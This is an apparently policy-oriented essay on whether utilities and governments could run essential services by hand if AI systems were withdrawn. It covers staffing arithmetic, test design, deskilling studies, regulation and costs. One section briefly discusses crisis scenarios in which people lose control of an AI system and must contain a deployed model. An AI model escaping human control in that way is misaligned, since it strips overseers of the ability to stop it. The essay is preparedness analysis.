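The people who would run the fallback also have to be reachable. Pinero (2026), in *What CI Fortify Asks Utilities to Spend*, argues that a small utility that has rehearsed manual operation will still fail if its four responders can't contact one another. Pinero works for BlackBerry, which sells emergency messaging, but an inspector can easily check whether responders are reachable by calling them all one night and counting how many answer.

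### How many people it takes to fill seven posts

Staff numbers are easy to underestimate because a control-room post needs someone in it day and night. A week has 168 hours. An employee on a 40-hour contract might work 34 of them on average, after holidays, sickness and training:

168 ÷ 34 = 4.9 people for each post

If AI has replaced seven such posts, restoring them takes about 35 people. A plan that lists seven names would cover those posts for about a day and a half each week. Twenty-five people would be enough if each worked 48 hours a week, but few teams could keep that up for three months.

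The inspector then removes the people who wouldn't be available. Suppose the plan does list 35 operators, but five have left, six are also on the list for chemical dosing, and four have never run the pumps without AI. The remaining 20 can fill only four of the seven posts:

20 × 34 ÷ 168 = 4.0 posts

Keeping 35 people practiced also takes operating time. If each works one eight-hour shift a month without AI, that makes 280 hours, or 40 hours for each of the seven posts. The utility would have to run its pumps by hand for about 5 percent of the month and give up the AI's savings during that time.

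### What each kind of test proves

Inspection shows that the parts of a fallback exist, but only a test shows that they work together.

| Test | What a pass proves | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise: managers talk through a withdrawal | People know their roles | Whether anyone can do the work |
| Component test: staff replace one AI system for a few hours | That replacement works by itself | Whether two fallbacks need the same people |
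| One shift with all the AI off | A way of working exists, with a measured output | Nights, tiredness, and stocks running down |
| Full withdrawal for the planning period | The capacity lasts, at least in that season | How it would cope if other functions lost AI too |

A test lasting one eight-hour shift covers 0.4 percent of a 90-day planning period. A five-day test is much more informative because it includes nights and handovers, and may be long enough for output to start changing. If a waterworks delivers 60 percent of its normal supply on the first day and 57 percent on the fifth, it is losing about 0.75 percentage points a day and would reach the 53 percent its pipes need on about the tenth day. The decline might level off, but the utility should find the cause before claiming that the fallback can last three months.

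Few operators will agree to a full 90-day test, which would cost them a quarter of their annual savings from AI and put their customers at some risk. An operator could instead run a single site without AI for the whole 90 days. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns, in its advice on cutting plants off from outside networks, that testing only some of the vital systems may miss dependencies. The site's chlorine orders, for example, might come from an office where the AI is still on. The operator therefore needs a second test, with the AI off everywhere for several days. Together, the two tests would reveal most of what a full withdrawal would, and the operator can calculate how long its stocks would last.

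A utility can also pass a test that it ought to have failed. An auditor should be suspicious if:

- **The test was short.** It may have ended before the first night shift or the first chemical delivery.
- **Managers knew the date.** They could cancel leave, fill the tanks and put their best people on shift. A regulator can announce the month but not the day, and warn only the engineers who would switch the AI back on.
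- **Demand was low.** Operators who meet all demand on a mild night in April have not shown that they could do so in a July heatwave.
- **The people who passed will soon retire.** Many power plants and water utilities are already losing skilled workers this way, CyberScoop reports. The auditor should recalculate the result without anyone due to leave before the next test.

Real emergencies are unscheduled tests of fallback capacity. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the state's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water. Pinero cites an FBI notice that utilities in at least seven states had incidents after 27 July, some of which degraded operations. Neither account describes how much work staff did by hand or for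 how long, so the attacks are weak evidence about manual capacity. State regulators could ask the utilities for those figures.

### Do people lose the skill?

Tests matter more if people forget how to work without AI. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from other countries say that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies recommend training, written procedures, and practice in checking the AI against other evidence, such as a temperature gauge or the sound of a machine.

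*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recounts older research that supports the concern. Arthur and colleagues found in 1998 that unused skills decay, and that skills for mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy decay faster than those for physical tasks. In 2014, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A pump operator might therefore remember how to open a valve but be slow to work out which one to open. A good test should include a fault that the operator has to diagnose.

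The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland and 1,443 procedures done without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent before to 22.4 percent after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes this as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because something else that changed over the same period could explain the drop.

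A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of procedures before AI and 30.0 percent after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3 and 27.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

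The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The trial could have missed a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to a rate of about 23 percent. These doctors had also used the AI for only about 180 procedures each.

Experiments on other tasks found losses within a much shorter time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but afterwards they did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.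 Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often. Scores with AI also overstated how well participants later did without it, which is a good reason not to accept normal output as evidence of what staff could do if AI were withdrawn.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sums up the field evidence for lost skill as one contested observational study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. That seems fair, but the colonoscopy studies probably understate the risk for some infrastructure, because the doctors still did every procedure themselves and the AI only pointed things out. An operator whose pumps run automatically gets no practice, and none of these studies measured people in that position.

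An organisation can lose more than individual skill. *AI Debris* (2026) describes the "capability debris" that may remain after an organisation removes an AI system: too few skilled staff, lost know-how that nobody wrote down, and less confidence in human decisions. Rehiring a few former operators would not restore all of this at once. Nobody knows how fast these losses occur in a control room, so a planner should use test results to decide how often to test. If operators do noticeably worse after six months without practice, they need to practise more often than that.

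### What the law requires now

Most operators of essential functions have no legal duty to be able to run them without AI.

| Rules | What they require | Must the service run without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US continuity rules for health data, the grid and banks | Emergency operation, incident response and recovery | No |
| EU AI Act | Robust high-risk systems that people can oversee | No |
| UK financial resilience rules | Important services stay within their impact tolerances | Only if the firm must plan for losing AI and can't use another AI |
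| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Risk management and testing of technology, and oversight of suppliers | Not expressly |
| CI Fortify | Vital systems run cut off from outside networks | No, and it is voluntary |

The American entries come from Perez, who examined the security rule for health data, two grid-security standards and the handbook that bank examiners use. A hospital could comply with the health data rule by planning to restore the same AI system quickly, but that plan would not help if a government had banned the system.

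The EU AI Act doesn't require fallback capacity either. Perez points out that under Article 15 providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans. The Act does require that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, but someone who can stop a system can't necessarily do its work. Shelby reports a provisional agreement in May 2026 to defer the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

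Financial firms have stricter duties, although the rules aren't specific to AI. Shelby explains that in the UK, an AI system that supports an important service counts as a resource that service depends on. The firm must map it, consider it when setting the impact tolerance, and include it in scenario tests. DORA, which has applied in the EU since January 2025, treats such a system as information technology, so the firm must manage its risks, test it and oversee its supplier.

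These rules leave a gap, because a bank could plan to replace one AI model with another and never test a wider withdrawal. UK regulators could close this gap without new legislation. Firms must stay within tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and after June 2026 it is hard to call a withdrawal implausible. A regulator could specify the loss of all large general-purpose models for three months and ask each firm for its test results. Shelby also notes that a named senior manager is accountable for each important service, so the regulator could ask that manager for the results.

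Water and power regulators often lack such a direct route. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* says that CISA can't compel anyone to follow CI Fortify, but that state regulators, sector-specific federal agencies, and insurers may in time turn parts of it into enforceable expectations. Westerling's *Minnesota Water System Attacks Prompt NAWC Call For Stronger Cybersecurity Standards* reports that an association of water companies called for stronger cybersecurity standards after the Minnesota attacks. If such standards are introduced, legislators could also require water utilities to deliver a stated quantity of water without AI for a stated time, and to prove in a test that they can.

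### The dispute over cost

People already disagree about the cost of the preparation CI Fortify calls for. Richard Forno, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Cybersecurity Dive that operators would need "a ton of resources on hot standby", meaning ready to take over at once, and that many companies would refuse to pay. Pinero replies that the programme doesn't require a duplicate plant. Most of the work is listing systems, mapping connections and practising manual operation, and Pinero thinks a utility with three operators could begin most of it without waiting for a new budget.

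The cost of a fallback staffed by human operators depends on whether the utility still employs them. Suppose an operator costs $80,000 a year. A utility that serves 500,000 people and has dismissed its operators would pay $2.8 million a year to employ 35 again, or $5.60 per resident. A utility of the same size that moved its 35 operators to maintenance and laboratory work would pay only for their practice. At one shift a month each, practice would take about as many hours as two full-time jobs and cost about $150,000 a year, or 30 cents per resident. During a withdrawal, their usual maintenance and laboratory work would pile up.

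Small utilities face the highest cost per resident. A town of 5,000 needs five operators to fill one post round the clock, which would cost $400,000 a year, or $80 per resident. ComplexDiscovery describes a $2.5 million New York programme to help smaller water utilities with cybersecurity. That sum would pay for about 31 such operators across the state for one year.

There are four main ways to pay, and a government can combine them:

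| Way to pay | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate, with firms bearing the cost | Large firms whose competitors face the same rule | Firms may do the least that passes |
| A charge on customers' bills | Utilities whose prices a regulator sets | Poor households may pay as much as rich ones |
| Public funding | Small utilities, and functions that many others need | The next budget may cut it |
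| A shared reserve | Simulators, instructors and spare parts | It runs short if everyone needs it at once |

A shared pool of operators would run short if many towns needed it at once, like the contractor that ten utilities all planned to hire from. Small towns could instead share a simulator and an instructor, and train their own road crews or retired operators to run the pumps.

There are serious objections to forcing firms to keep idle capacity. Customers pay for people and equipment that they may never need. Firms could lose business to foreign rivals that don't have the same duty. A rule that fixed the number of operators would discourage cheaper solutions, such as simpler controls that need fewer people, and idle staff would lose their skills anyway. Some firms might decide against useful AI because the fallback would cost more than the AI saved.

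A firm left to choose will probably keep too little fallback capacity. If a water utility fails, it loses some revenue, but hospitals, factories and households bear most of the harm. Governments already require some idle capacity for this reason, such as power stations kept ready to restart the grid after a blackout. A mandate seems justified for lifeline functions if it specifies the output the fallback must deliver and how it will be tested, and lets each firm find the cheapest way to pass. Where passing still costs $80 per resident, public money should cover most of it. For other functions, requiring firms to disclose their test results may be enough.

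Industry groups are also asking for government action. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including some on resilience during disruption. The coalition is mainly concerned about attackers who use AI, but a plant that can run by hand is better prepared both for such attacks and for the withdrawal of AI.

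### Whether the government could use the capacity

Somebody in government also has to decide on a withdrawal, tell operators to switch over, and allocate scarce fuel. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a government could do this. It lists 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a model already in use. Raters then judge whether each capability would help in each of 28 crisis scenarios, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

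In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65. They judged that all but one generally needed preparation before the crisis. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. Some arithmetic shows how demanding that is. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would be:

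0.9¹² = 28%

The ratings are preliminary. The team scored the capabilities itself, each at most twice, and says it is not firmly committed to the exact ranking. The method identifies which capabilities a government needs but does not assess whether any particular government has them.

The UK has a process that could be used to check whether fallback capacity exists. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the findings. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for working out which capabilities the government needs across departments for an AI crisis. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and checking the government's existing contacts with AI companies, their customers and other regulators.

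The lead institution should also keep the results of the fallback tests, including the output each operator achieved and the test's length and date. An official deciding whether to withdraw a model could then see which towns might lose their water and by when. If a town's last test is three years old and half the people who passed it have retired, the official should assume that the town can't run its pumps without AI.
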